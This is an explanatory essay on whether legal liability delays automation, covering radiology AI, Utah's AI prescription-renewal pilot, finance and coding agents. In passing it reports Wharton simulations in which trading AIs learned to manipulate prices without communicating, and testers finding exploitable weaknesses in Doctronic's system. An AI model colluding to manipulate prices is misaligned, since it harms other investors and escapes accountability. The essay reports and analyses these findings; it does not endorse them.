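In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists. A year later researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists and needed less than a second per scan. Yet American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology in 2025, 4% more than the year before, and vacancy rates were also at a record high. Radiologists earned $520,000 on average, over 48% more than in 2015.

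Mousa lists the reluctance of insurers and regulators among the causes, but gives other explanations that deserve as much weight. This may not be a simple case of liability holding back a machine that can do the job.

Radiology software performs worse in hospitals than in tests. CheXNet was built to answer one question about one type of image, and a radiologist would need dozens of such models to cover a day's work. Stroke, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60% of the models but only a minority of the scans. Accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points when a model is used on images from a hospital that didn't supply its training data. Among the models from 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from a single hospital. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Hospitals would want a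 person to catch such errors even if nobody could sue.

Computer-aided detection had already proved similarly disappointing. It helped radiologists find more cancers in controlled trials, but a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 community clinics found no such benefit. The seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies but found no more cancer than before. Medicare stopped paying extra for the software in 2018.

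Radiologists also do much besides reading scans. A 2012 study of three hospitals found that staff radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images, and more on supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. The figure may be too low today because many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans, as one reader of Mousa's article pointed out.

When scans become quicker, doctors order more of them. Hospitals switched from film to digital images in the early 2000s. At Vancouver General, the switch raised radiologists' productivity by 27% for ordinary X-rays and 98% for CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose by 60%.

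Together, these last two explanations make employment a poor test of automation. If reading was 36% of a radiologist's work and software took over all of it, each scan would need 64% as much of a radiologist's time. A 56% increase in scans would then keep every radiologist employed, and the increase that followed digitisation was slightly larger. So demand for radiologists could stay at a record level whether or not liability was blocking unsupervised reading.

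Hospitals' use of the software when a doctor still signs is a better test, because their malpractice cover remains in place. If liability were the main obstacle, assisted reading should be nearly universal. But a 2024 investigation estimated that only 48% of radiologists used AI, and in a 2025 survey, just 19% of those who had begun trying or using it in radiology reported a high degree of success. The software was probably often not useful enough, whoever was liable. AI has improved quickly since then, so its limitations may explain less of the delay now. The malpractice wording is a serious barrier to unsupervised reading, but in 2025 few systems were good enough for it to be the only barrier.

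### When a radiologist overrules the AI

Insurance may cover an AI-assisted reading, but the AI's opinion can still make the radiologist easier to sue. The experimental psychologist Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this with mock jurors in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*.

The researchers gave 282 people an invented lawsuit. A 50-year-old comes to an emergency department with sudden neurological symptoms and has a brain scan. The AI correctly flags the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist sees no bleeding. Doctors therefore give the patient t-PA, a drug that breaks up clots and is dangerous for anyone with a bleed, and the patient suffers irreversible brain damage. Each participant was randomly assigned one of two versions of the case. In one, the radiologist looked at the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the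 radiologist read it first without the AI and then again with it. The participants decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

The mistake and the injury were the same in both versions, but 106 of 142 participants (75%) sided with the patient after a single reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) after a double reading. Given the sample sizes, the true gap is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points.

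Other experiments by the group varied what people knew about the AI. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that people blame a radiologist more for missing something the AI caught than for missing it when no AI was used. They blame the radiologist less if they learn how often the AI is wrong. Bernstein suspects that publicity around AI leads jurors to overestimate its accuracy.

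A radiologist who knows this has a reason to agree with the AI. Suppose the AI flags a bleed that the radiologist thinks has only a 2% chance of being real, and that missing a real one leads to a $1 million lawsuit. If juries decide as these participants did, overruling the AI costs about $15,000 in expected damages after a single reading and $10,600 after a double reading. Accepting the flag costs almost nothing. But in the other 98% of cases, the patient has no bleed and may have a stroke that needs the drug. A patient who went untreated could also sue, but the radiologist could point out that the AI had reported a bleed too.

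Doctors may defer to software even when they aren't thinking about lawsuits. Mousa describes a 2004 experiment in which breast screening specialists using computer prompts found barely half of the cancers, while a second group reading the same films without prompts found 68%. The gap was widest when the software had missed the cancer, apparently because doctors took the absence of a prompt as reassurance. A 2011 review found that clinicians who received wrong advice from a system were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than those working without it. That software was much cruder than today's, but Bernstein's group found that current AI also led radiologists into errors on scans they had read correctly alone.

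If doctors tend to follow the AI, and fear of blame strengthens the habit, they will catch fewer errors before signing off than insurers expect. Having radiologists read the scan first without the AI helps with both problems, because they form an independent opinion and can later prove it. But this takes longer, so a hospital that bought the software to save reading time would give up some of that saving to reduce its liability exposure.

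The jury study has several limits. Participants read a short summary of one case, without hearing from lawyers or expert witnesses or deliberating with other jurors. The AI in the case was right, and participants did not have to decide how much money to award. The study also measured blame rather than doctors' behaviour, so the pressure on radiologists is an inference from participants' answers.

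### An eye test whose maker pays

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 to look for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina that can blind people with diabetes, without a doctor reading the images. The authorisation covers only adults with no earlier diagnosis of the disease, and the system needs two photographs of the back of the eye, each at least 1,000 pixels square. If glare, a small pupil or poor focus spoils the photographs, the software must stop and refer the patient to an eye specialist.

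Its developer, Digital Diagnostics, carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by the software's misreadings. Without that promise, a clinic that had always sent its diabetic patients to an outside specialist would bear the cost of a new liability, like the clinic in the invented scan example. The indemnity passes most of that cost back to the developer.

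The developer is well placed to bear liability because the narrow conditions make failures easier to predict. Those conditions also limit the developer's promise to cover the clinic, which applies only if the clinic followed the FDA's label exactly. If a nurse screens somebody who already has a diagnosis, the clinic may have to pay for the mistake. Even when the promise applies, the clinic can collect only if the developer or its insurer has the money.

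IDx-DR shows that a company can take over the liability for an unsupervised diagnosis and sell the product. The case doesn't show whether the indemnity persuaded clinics, because the FDA's permission and a reliable test were also necessary. Evidence from clinics that received the same offer without the indemnity would help answer that question.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Doctronic's prescription renewal system in Utah covers a wider range of decisions. A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or an old label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. The system checks the prescription against a national database and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The agreement lists 192 drugs, from vitamins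 to anticoagulants. The Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026), put renewals at roughly 80% of all medication activity, so the potential market is very large.

Utah set aside its conduct rules and relaxed some telehealth requirements, but patients kept their right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets anyone harmed seek any legal remedy from Doctronic and requires the company to protect the state agencies from claims. On paper, then, Doctronic had accepted the liability, and Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that the company describes its malpractice policy as the first of its kind.

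Doctronic, however, told users in its website's terms of service that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) objected in a memorandum that May, reasoning that a company whose AI helps issue prescriptions exercises the kind of judgment that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the waiver and lifting the cap for renewals. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, later listed clearer liability terms among the changes to the pilot. The office's current rules forbid participants from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm and require them either to buy malpractice insurance that covers the AI or to insure themselves.

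| | IDx-DR | Doctronic in Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Screening for one eye disease | Renewing any of about 190 drugs |
| Permission | FDA authorisation | Temporary state waiver |
| Does a doctor check each result? | No | Yes, in the first phase |
| Company's responsibility | Reimburses clinics if they follow the label | Insures itself against patients' malpractice claims |

A doctor's name stays on every Doctronic prescription, even in the later phases. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each company must employ a licensed physician as the official prescriber, who either approves renewals directly or sets the protocol that the AI follows. That physician could be sued over a renewal that no doctor had seen. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law at Stanford, has called the contract murky about Doctronic's accountability, and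 told Stanford Law School that courts haven't resolved such claims, mostly because nobody has brought them.

The rule that doctors must review 250 renewals in each group of medicines is stricter than the original plan. Under that plan, doctors would have reviewed renewals for the first 250 patients in total before the prescriptions reached a pharmacy, renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then a sample of 5 to 10% each month. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, doctors will review at least 2,250 prescriptions before they reach a pharmacy, instead of 250. The office must also approve each group's move to the second phase.

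This is a sensible change, since a good record with antihistamines is little evidence of safety with blood thinners. But 250 cases are too few to rule out rare dangerous renewals. Even if doctors found none, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%.

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. News reports give the doctors' rate of agreement with the AI as either 91% or 97%, because the state's data sheet measures two things. The first doctor accepted 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended and wanted more information about the rest. A second doctor then looked at those, and for 97% of recommendations at least one of the two doctors was satisfied. Converted into approximate numbers, the percentages in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* and Fierce Healthcare look like this:

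| Out of every 1,000 requests | |
|---|---|
| **AI recommended renewal** | **720** |
| First doctor agreed | 655 |
| First doctor wanted more information, second was satisfied | 43 |
| Neither doctor was satisfied | 22 |
| **AI passed the case to a doctor** | **280** |
| Doctor agreed that this was necessary | 193 |
| Doctor thought it too cautious | 87 |

The 91% is the better guide to what the doctor's check adds. Nobody rechecked the 655 renewals that the first doctor accepted, so second opinions on the cases where that doctor hesitated could raise the score but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. In the AI's favour, doctors agreed with it as often as with each other, and most disagreements involved mild risks, according to the state's slides. The state has begun an independent evaluation.

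About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but outside testers had found weaknesses that a malicious user might exploit. The office also had no robust evidence yet that the service benefited patients.

In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live and asked the state to suspend it at once. The board argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the treatment still works. Without these checks, patients may spend years on an outdated prescription. The American College of Physicians and the consumer group Public Citizen (2026) made similar objections.

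The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a doctor was reviewing every renewal. The doctor's review answers the demand for an immediate suspension, but not the board's underlying objection to renewals without that review.

The AI office's May memorandum addresses the objection more directly by comparing the AI with what patients get now. Clinicians often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and telehealth companies renew medicines for patients whose records they have never seen. A Utah pharmacist can already supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. More than a fifth of adults in the state have no regular primary care provider, so some of them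 may run out of medicine without the AI.

The office concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and missing test results matter most in long-term illness. It therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records, but not require it, and proposed extra checks for the riskier drugs. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for instance, would answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. The state has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

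The pilot was still in its first phase in August 2026, and the agreement's initial term ran until October. The office may extend it up to twice, by 12 months each time, but must decide on each extension separately.

The waiver is weak evidence about liability because it didn't change patients' claims. Doctronic's decision to stay when the state moved to remove its disclaimers is more relevant, but a doctor was approving every renewal, so the company faced little of the risk that matters. Its decision will be more informative when it can drop the doctor for a group of medicines and has to judge whether its insurance is good enough.

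Federal law could also have stopped the pilot, but the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene.

Utah seems to decide which tasks to open to AI first based more on potential harm than on the risk of lawsuits. Its AI office says it is less willing to test a use if a wrong answer would do more damage or be harder to undo. It started with prescription renewals because the task is narrow, and it has excluded emergency care and unstable patients. By October it had moved on to first prescriptions. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that Nolla Health's AI may prescribe for acne, with three stages of physician review. The state limits it to approved topical treatments for mild cases. This still goes beyond what Utah allowed in January, and Mello had warned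 that approving one use of AI tends to lead quickly to much larger ones.

### Who should bear the loss

The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of American doctors, has argued since November 2023, when it published its AI principles, that the law should limit physicians' liability for using AI. The mock-jury experiments support its case, because they suggest that a radiologist who wrongly overrules the software may face more blame than one who had no software. Yet hospitals may expect doctors to use the software, and doctors can't inspect how it works. If the developer paid instead, it would have a stronger reason to improve the product.

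The main objection to a legal shield for doctors is that they might stop checking, as experts do in the economic models described earlier when somebody else pays for the harm. A doctor's signature could therefore lose much of its value under a broad shield. Patients could also go without compensation if the developer had no money or had disclaimed responsibility, as Doctronic's terms tried to do.

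A narrower shield that protected only doctors who recorded their own opinion before seeing the AI's would avoid some of this. A time-stamped first reading would give courts fairly good evidence of real supervision, which the compromise considered by De Chiara and colleagues requires. Bernstein's participants already seemed to give doctors credit for a first reading. But the extra reading time would be hard to justify for routine scans where the AI is rarely wrong.

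The Cicero Institute, a think tank in Texas, has drafted a model bill for licensing medical AI. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI systems that increasingly act like clinicians need common standards of readiness for practice. Utah's officials have sketched a scheme in which the FDA evaluates an AI's training, the state supervises a "digital residency", and the licensing division disciplines the AI afterwards. Utah now waives its rules for one company at a time. Licensing would give every developer a way past those rules, so tasks that the law currently reserves for people could be automated sooner.

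A licence would not by itself decide who pays for mistakes. A developer could meet every clinical standard and still be unable to pay a court judgment, which is why Utah's insurance requirement matters more to an injured patient than its approval process. Software also changes faster than doctors do. Mello warns that vendors may change a system substantially after adoption without facing the same scrutiny again, so a licence for one version could cover a very different one. The American College of Physicians has a more basic objection. It opposes any AI that approves renewals without a doctor reviewing and answering for them at the time, and licensing the machine would not meet that objection. Doctors have a financial interest in remaining necessary, but their concern about missing test results is reasonable, and Utah's own AI office shares it.

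## Applying the test to finance

Mistakes in driving and medicine usually hurt someone else, but in finance the firm that makes the mistake is often the first to lose money. A bank may trade with its own funds, screen card payments, make loans and give advice, and a different party loses money from a bad decision in each case. Comparing these tasks shows whether firms automate first where they face the least risk from customers and courts.

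### Four tasks and who loses

In proprietary trading, a firm buys and sells with its own money. A bad trade costs the firm but rarely gives anyone a legal claim, so liability exposure is low even though the financial risk is high. Fraud screening, in which software approves or blocks card payments, also has low exposure, because a customer whose card is wrongly declined can usually pay another way. Exposure is higher for financial advisers, who owe customers a duty to make suitable recommendations, and for lenders, who must obey anti-discrimination laws such as the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. If liability sets the order of automation, trading and fraud screening should come before lending and advice.

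The dates in this table are approximate.

| Task | Who loses from a bad decision | When machines began deciding alone on a large scale | How soon the firm learns it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary trading | The firm | 1990s and 2000s | Seconds to days |
| Card fraud screening | The bank or shop if it misses a fraud; the customer, briefly, if it blocks a good payment | Early 1990s | Weeks |
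| Consumer lending | The lender if the borrower defaults; the applicant if wrongly refused | 1990s | Months to years |
| Personal advice | The customer, who may have a claim | After 2010, mostly for simple portfolios | Years to decades |

Lending doesn't fit the liability ranking well. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy a large share of American mortgages, released automated underwriting software in 1995. That was only a few years after card issuers began using neural networks to catch fraud, and about fifteen years before online "robo-advisers" became widely available. The last column predicts the order at least as well as liability does. Lenders could train and test a scoring system on decades of repayment records. An adviser may not learn for twenty years whether a pension plan was right, and never learns how a different plan would have turned out.

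Discrimination law may have encouraged automated lending. US rules let a statistically sound scoring system use an applicant's age, provided it doesn't count old age against anyone. A loan officer who judges case by case has less freedom to consider age. A scoring system also treats identical applicants identically, which helps a lender answer a claim that its staff favoured one group. But if the system is biased, the lender repeats the same mistake with every applicant.

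Newer laws single out lending. The EU's AI Act will apply its high-risk rules to credit scoring from December 2027 but exempts fraud detection, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which handles payment disputes for shops. From January 2027, Colorado will require companies that use automated tools for big decisions such as lending to tell people they are using them and to explain bad outcomes.

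Banks would probably have automated fraud screening early even if liability had no effect on the order. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bank handles 100,000 card payments of $50, of which 100 are fraudulent. Software stops 90 of the frauds, saving $4,500, and wrongly blocks 400 good payments at a cost of $2 each, or $800. Paying a clerk 50 cents to check each payment would cost $50,000, ten times the value of all the fraud, so no bank would do it under any liability law.

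The law still affects whether the bank screens payments at all. American and British law puts much of the loss from unauthorised payments on banks, which gives the bank a financial reason to run the software. If customers had to bear the fraud, the bank would be spending $800 to save them $4,500.

### How much British firms let AI decide

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, published their latest survey of AI on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about AI agents.

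| What the firm's AI agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within preset rules | 46% |
| Act alone except where certain actions need approval | 22% |
| Start and complete actions with little human involvement at the time | 2% |

Two per cent of 105 is about two firms. However, an agent working within preset rules may act without anyone checking each action, so some of the 46% have probably automated tasks too.

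Quinn's *Bank of England Survey Finds 75% of FS Firms Now Use AI* reports that the previous survey, in 2024, covered 118 firms. According to The Stack, 2% of the AI uses the survey counted involved fully autonomous decision-making, while 55% involved some automated decision-making. That 2% is a share of uses rather than firms, so comparing it with the later survey's 2% doesn't show that autonomy stayed the same for two years.

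In the 2026 survey, 16% of firms used agents for automated messages to customers. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to within a year, for any one of three other tasks: executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes. If liability were the main obstacle, trading should be much more common than the other two, since a bad trade with the firm's own money gives customers no grounds for complaint. But none of the three exceeded 9%, so any lead for trading was small.

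The large trading firms JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater also do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarises in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). Yet older algorithms have traded without human approval for decades. The firm bears the loss in both cases, so liability doesn't explain why it trusts one kind of software and not the other. The older algorithms follow rules that staff can test against past prices, while an AI agent's behaviour is harder to predict.

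The survey gives this explanation some support. Only 24% of firms said they understood their suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about safety. When asked what held back their use of outside AI, 40% cited security and operational resilience, and 34% cited the difficulty of seeing how the systems work. A firm would have both worries about software that could lose its own money.

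### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A firm that pays for its own mistakes has a strong reason to avoid them, but Knight Capital shows why that may not be enough. In 2012 Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what went wrong in an order the following year:

1. The New York Stock Exchange was due to start a new programme for small investors' orders on 1 August 2012. Knight rewrote part of its order-routing software to take part, and reused a setting that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg.
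2. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but never deleted it. A change to the software in 2005 had also disconnected the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete.
3. In late July a technician installed the new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last. Nobody checked the work.
4. On the morning of 1 August, before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error. Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
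5. When trading began, the eighth server received customers' orders carrying the reused setting. Power Peg started up and kept sending trades without stopping.
6. Engineers tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven working servers, which made those servers run Power Peg as well.

While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. Getting out of these positions cost over $460 million. Knight needed a $400 million rescue from investors within days, and a rival, Getco, agreed to take it over that December.

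Knight's trades also exposed other people to losses. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight's trades made up over half the volume. Exchanges cancelled trades in only six stocks, so an investor who bought one of the others at an inflated price usually bore the pure financial loss. Knight's own loss is a poor measure of the social harm, because much of the $460 million went to the traders on the other side. The larger danger was that a firm handling a tenth of the market might collapse with billions of dollars of trades unsettled.

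The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of the $460 million it had already lost. The risk of losing $460 million hadn't led the firm to check its eighth server, so the risk of a much smaller fine was unlikely to make it more careful. Regulators instead rely mainly on rules about how firms must trade. The SEC's 2010 Market Access Rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that stop an order before it reaches an exchange if it would breach a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks wrong. The broker must review the controls every year, and its chief executive must certify them. EU rules also limit the number of messages an algorithm can send and require a "kill" function that cancels all of a firm's outstanding orders at once.

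Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under this rule. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop trading. The positions grew to more than 3,000 times that amount.

Pre-trade controls don't require human sign-off, which would be useless at this speed. They let firms keep trading automatically while limiting how much damage one faulty program can do. But a limit on each firm's orders does little if many firms make reasonable-looking trades in the same direction at once. In November 2026 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that AI agents responding to similar information could worsen price swings and shortages of ready cash, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). In simulations by researchers at the Wharton business school, AI programs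 that traded with one another could end up manipulating prices without communicating, by learning how the others responded. No single firm's loss would reflect that harm, and a victim would struggle to say whom to sue.

### Penalties for automating too little

Banks must also monitor customers' payments for money laundering and other crimes, and they can face legal penalties for automating too little of this work.

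In October 2020, Australia's Federal Court ordered the bank Westpac to pay A$1.3 billion for more than 23 million breaches of the country's anti-money-laundering law. Most were late reports of 19.5 million international transfers. AUSTRAC, the financial crime regulator, also complained about the bank's automated monitoring. Westpac had known since at least 2013 that frequent small payments to the Philippines and other parts of South-East Asia could be a sign of child exploitation. It didn't set up suitable automated detection on LitePay, its cheap service for small overseas transfers, until June 2018.

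The court set one penalty for everything, so nobody can say how much of it was for poor monitoring. Automation played a larger part in an earlier Australian case. Commonwealth Bank agreed in 2018 to pay A$700 million over failures that included monitoring software that had not worked properly on 778,370 accounts for up to three years. In Britain, the FCA fined HSBC £63.9 million in 2021 specifically for weaknesses in its automated transaction monitoring.

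These penalties go to governments rather than victims, but they enter the firm's decision rule in the same way as damages. Suppose a bank handles 10 million transfers a year, of which 1,000 ought to be reported, and expects to pay $10,000 for each one it misses. Clerks can check only 1% of transfers, so they miss about 990 and the bank expects $9.9 million in penalties. Software that checks every transfer but misses 300 of the 1,000 would cut expected penalties by $6.9 million, to $3 million, so the bank would buy it even if it saved nothing on wages.

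Liability exposure can therefore speed up automation as well as delay it. The bank, like a clinic that employs its own radiologists, already pays for what its staff miss. Volume is another reason to automate. A clerk who spent five minutes on each of Westpac's 19.5 million transfers would need about 900 working years to check them all, so cost alone would have led the bank to use software. The penalties are more likely to have affected how thorough the software was and how soon banks installed it than whether they used it.

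The resulting automation isn't necessarily safe. A bank pays heavily for missing a criminal but usually little for freezing an innocent person's account, so it has a reason to make the software flag too many payments. In most banks, staff investigate the flagged payments, which gives innocent customers some protection, but nobody looks at most of the payments the software clears. A bank can also stop offering the service, as the suppliers of implant materials did. Westpac closed LitePay within days of AUSTRAC's lawsuit in 2019.

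### Who pays when an AI agent shops

As of 2026, payment companies want AI agents to buy things for consumers, but it is still unclear who must pay when an agent makes a mistake. In *What if a rogue AI agent goes on a spending spree?*, Ruth Umoh of Fortune describes an agent that stays within its budget but books a nonrefundable flight for the wrong date, with no theft involved and no error by the airline.

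Existing law mostly concerns stolen cards and passwords. The table is based on Chargeflow's summary of the rules, and on Mondaq for disputes over credit card purchases.

| How the customer pays | Customer's legal liability if a thief pays | If the customer's own agent goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| US debit card or bank transfer | $50 if reported within two business days and up to $500 after that; no limit on later transfers if the customer misses a 60-day deadline | Possibly the whole amount |
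| US credit card | At most $50 | Possibly the whole amount, but the customer can dispute goods that don't arrive as agreed |
| UK bank account | Usually nothing, unless the customer was dishonest or grossly negligent | Depends on whether the purchase was within the customer's consent |

The uncertainty over American debit cards comes from an official interpretation written with people in mind. Under it, if you lend your card to a relative who spends more than you allowed, you are liable for everything they spend until you tell the bank they may no longer use it. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) warns that the same reasoning could make consumers liable for their agents' mistakes. The association represents banks, which would benefit from that reading. John Lande, a lawyer, warns in *New Reg E Liability* that agents could greatly increase what banks owe. That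 could happen if courts decided that software isn't a person to whom the customer lent the card, and treated its unwanted purchases as unauthorised. Chargeflow found no guidance on the question from the US consumer finance regulator as of November 2026.

Visa's rules, in the edition of 24 October 2026, make the cardholder responsible for anything an agent provider does. The provider must get the cardholder's consent, use only the criteria the cardholder set, put an expiry date on the instructions and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. Visa didn't create a new way to dispute an agent's purchases. Mastercard requires clear instructions from the user and an agent that others can verify, but its published principles don't assign liability. These are private rules, so they can't take away rights that a statute gives consumers.

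Regulators have mostly restated existing duties. On 23 November 2026 the FCA published a statement on AI agents. Sinziana Albu reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for the AI they use, even if another company built it. The FCA also asked firms to consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on if they did. A technology company whose agent gives financial advice or arranges loans may need the FCA's authorisation. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), the FCA describes two main options for consumers: approving each transaction or letting the agent act within set limits. The Treasury had asked separately whether the law on consent and liability should change, but had not published its response by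 mid-November.

In the United States, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September that it was too early for new laws on AI agents, but warned companies not to use agents to escape blame. At a banking conference in November, a New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions (PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026)). That rule would be hard to apply to the flight example, where the agent kept to its budget and the customer may have given a vague instruction.

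Banks and developers have so far been careful about letting agents buy freely. If Visa's rule settled the matter, they would have little to lose, and the liability explanation would predict rapid automation. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet on 13 November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and users must approve every payment with a biometric check such as a face scan. OpenAI plans to add spending limits and pre-approved purchases but has given no date. Legal uncertainty may be one reason for the approval step. Another is that consumers are hesitant to let agents spend their money, as Tatiana Sataua reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout*. Their hesitation may itself be about liability, because the consumer now decides whether to automate and would bear the loss.

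Researchers could test whether liability affects what people let agents do by comparing debit and credit card purchases. The same agent can buy the same item with either card, but the customer has more grounds to dispute a credit card purchase. If people let agents buy without approval on credit cards but insist on approving debit card purchases, liability is probably affecting their choice. Researchers would need to compare the same customers' purchases on both cards, since people who prefer credit cards may differ in other ways.

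Agents may also move payments to systems that protect buyers less. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that some crypto and AI companies are building payment systems outside the card networks, partly to avoid the fees that shops pay. Those fees help fund the networks' promise that cardholders owe nothing for unauthorised payments. An agent told to find the lowest price might choose the cheaper system, and its owner might learn only after a bad purchase that nobody had agreed to refund it.

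## Applying the test to software agents

An AI agent is a model with tools that let it act, for example by running code or sending a message. OpenAI's shopping agent needs a biometric check before each purchase, but many programmers let a coding agent edit files and run commands without approving each step. Coding is the leading use for agents. Mistakes in code rarely result in large damages, so light liability might explain why coding is ahead, but two other explanations predict the same thing.

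### Why coding might come first

Models learn programming more easily than most office work. Programmers have published vast amounts of code, and AI developers can train a model by running its programs against automatic tests and rewarding the ones that pass. Customers can also test the code before they rely on it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that such testing makes it easier to trust an agent and catch its mistakes, while checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort.

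Wages could matter too. Programmers earn more than filing clerks, so the saving $S$ in the decision rule is larger for an hour of programming.

The liability explanation starts from the fact that a firm usually owes little when software fails. Most of the damage is financial, and people who have no contract with the firm can seldom recover financial losses in tort. Programmers keep earlier versions of their code and can restore them. Contracts between businesses also commonly exclude lost profits and cap other damages at the fees the customer paid over the previous year.

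Caps like these can leave most of a loss with the last customer in the chain. Suppose a booking-software company has 100 customers who each pay it $100 a month, and it pays a hosting company $500 a month. All the contracts cap damages at a year's fees. A failure at the hosting company costs each customer $6,000, or $600,000 in total.

| Who (invented figures) | Most it would bear | Share of the loss |
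|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | $6,000, paid to the software company | 1% |
| Software company | $114,000, after paying its customers $120,000 and recovering $6,000 | 19% |
| Customers | $480,000, or more if they can't prove a breach of contract | 80% or more |

### What people use agents for

Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls, each a single action by an agent, from customers who connect to Claude through its programming interface (API). Software engineering accounted for nearly half. The smaller uses it names are business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce, each making up no more than a few percent of the calls. That list does not include medicine or law.

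Coding is less dominant in Claude's use as a whole. In the June edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) puts computing and mathematical work at roughly 30% of use, compared with 4% of American jobs. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* shows that business and financial operations fell from 6% of use on the Claude.ai chat service to only 3% over about eight months, ending in August 2025 (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025).

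In the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) also describes coding tasks moving from assisted chat to more automated work through the API. The marketing news site PPC Land reports that computing's share of API use had grown by 14% since August 2025, while its share on Claude.ai had fallen by 18%.

These figures describe Anthropic's customers, and the company sells a popular coding agent, Claude Code. OpenAI's researchers found in 2025 that only about 4% of messages on consumer ChatGPT accounts concerned programming. Those were mostly conversations rather than agents at work, so the two findings are compatible, but programming's share of use depends heavily on the product. Looking beyond Claude's own traffic, Anthropic reports that the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, has more than doubled since late 2025.

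Counting tool calls also inflates coding's share, because a programming job can involve dozens of small edits. If ten coding jobs took 50 actions each and 50 other jobs took ten each, coding would account for half of the actions but only a sixth of the jobs.

About 80% of the actions in Anthropic's sample came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 actions. Claude made these judgments and sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the 73% may be too high. But a customer may also review an agent's work later, in a system Anthropic can't see, so the remaining 27% is not a measure of automation.

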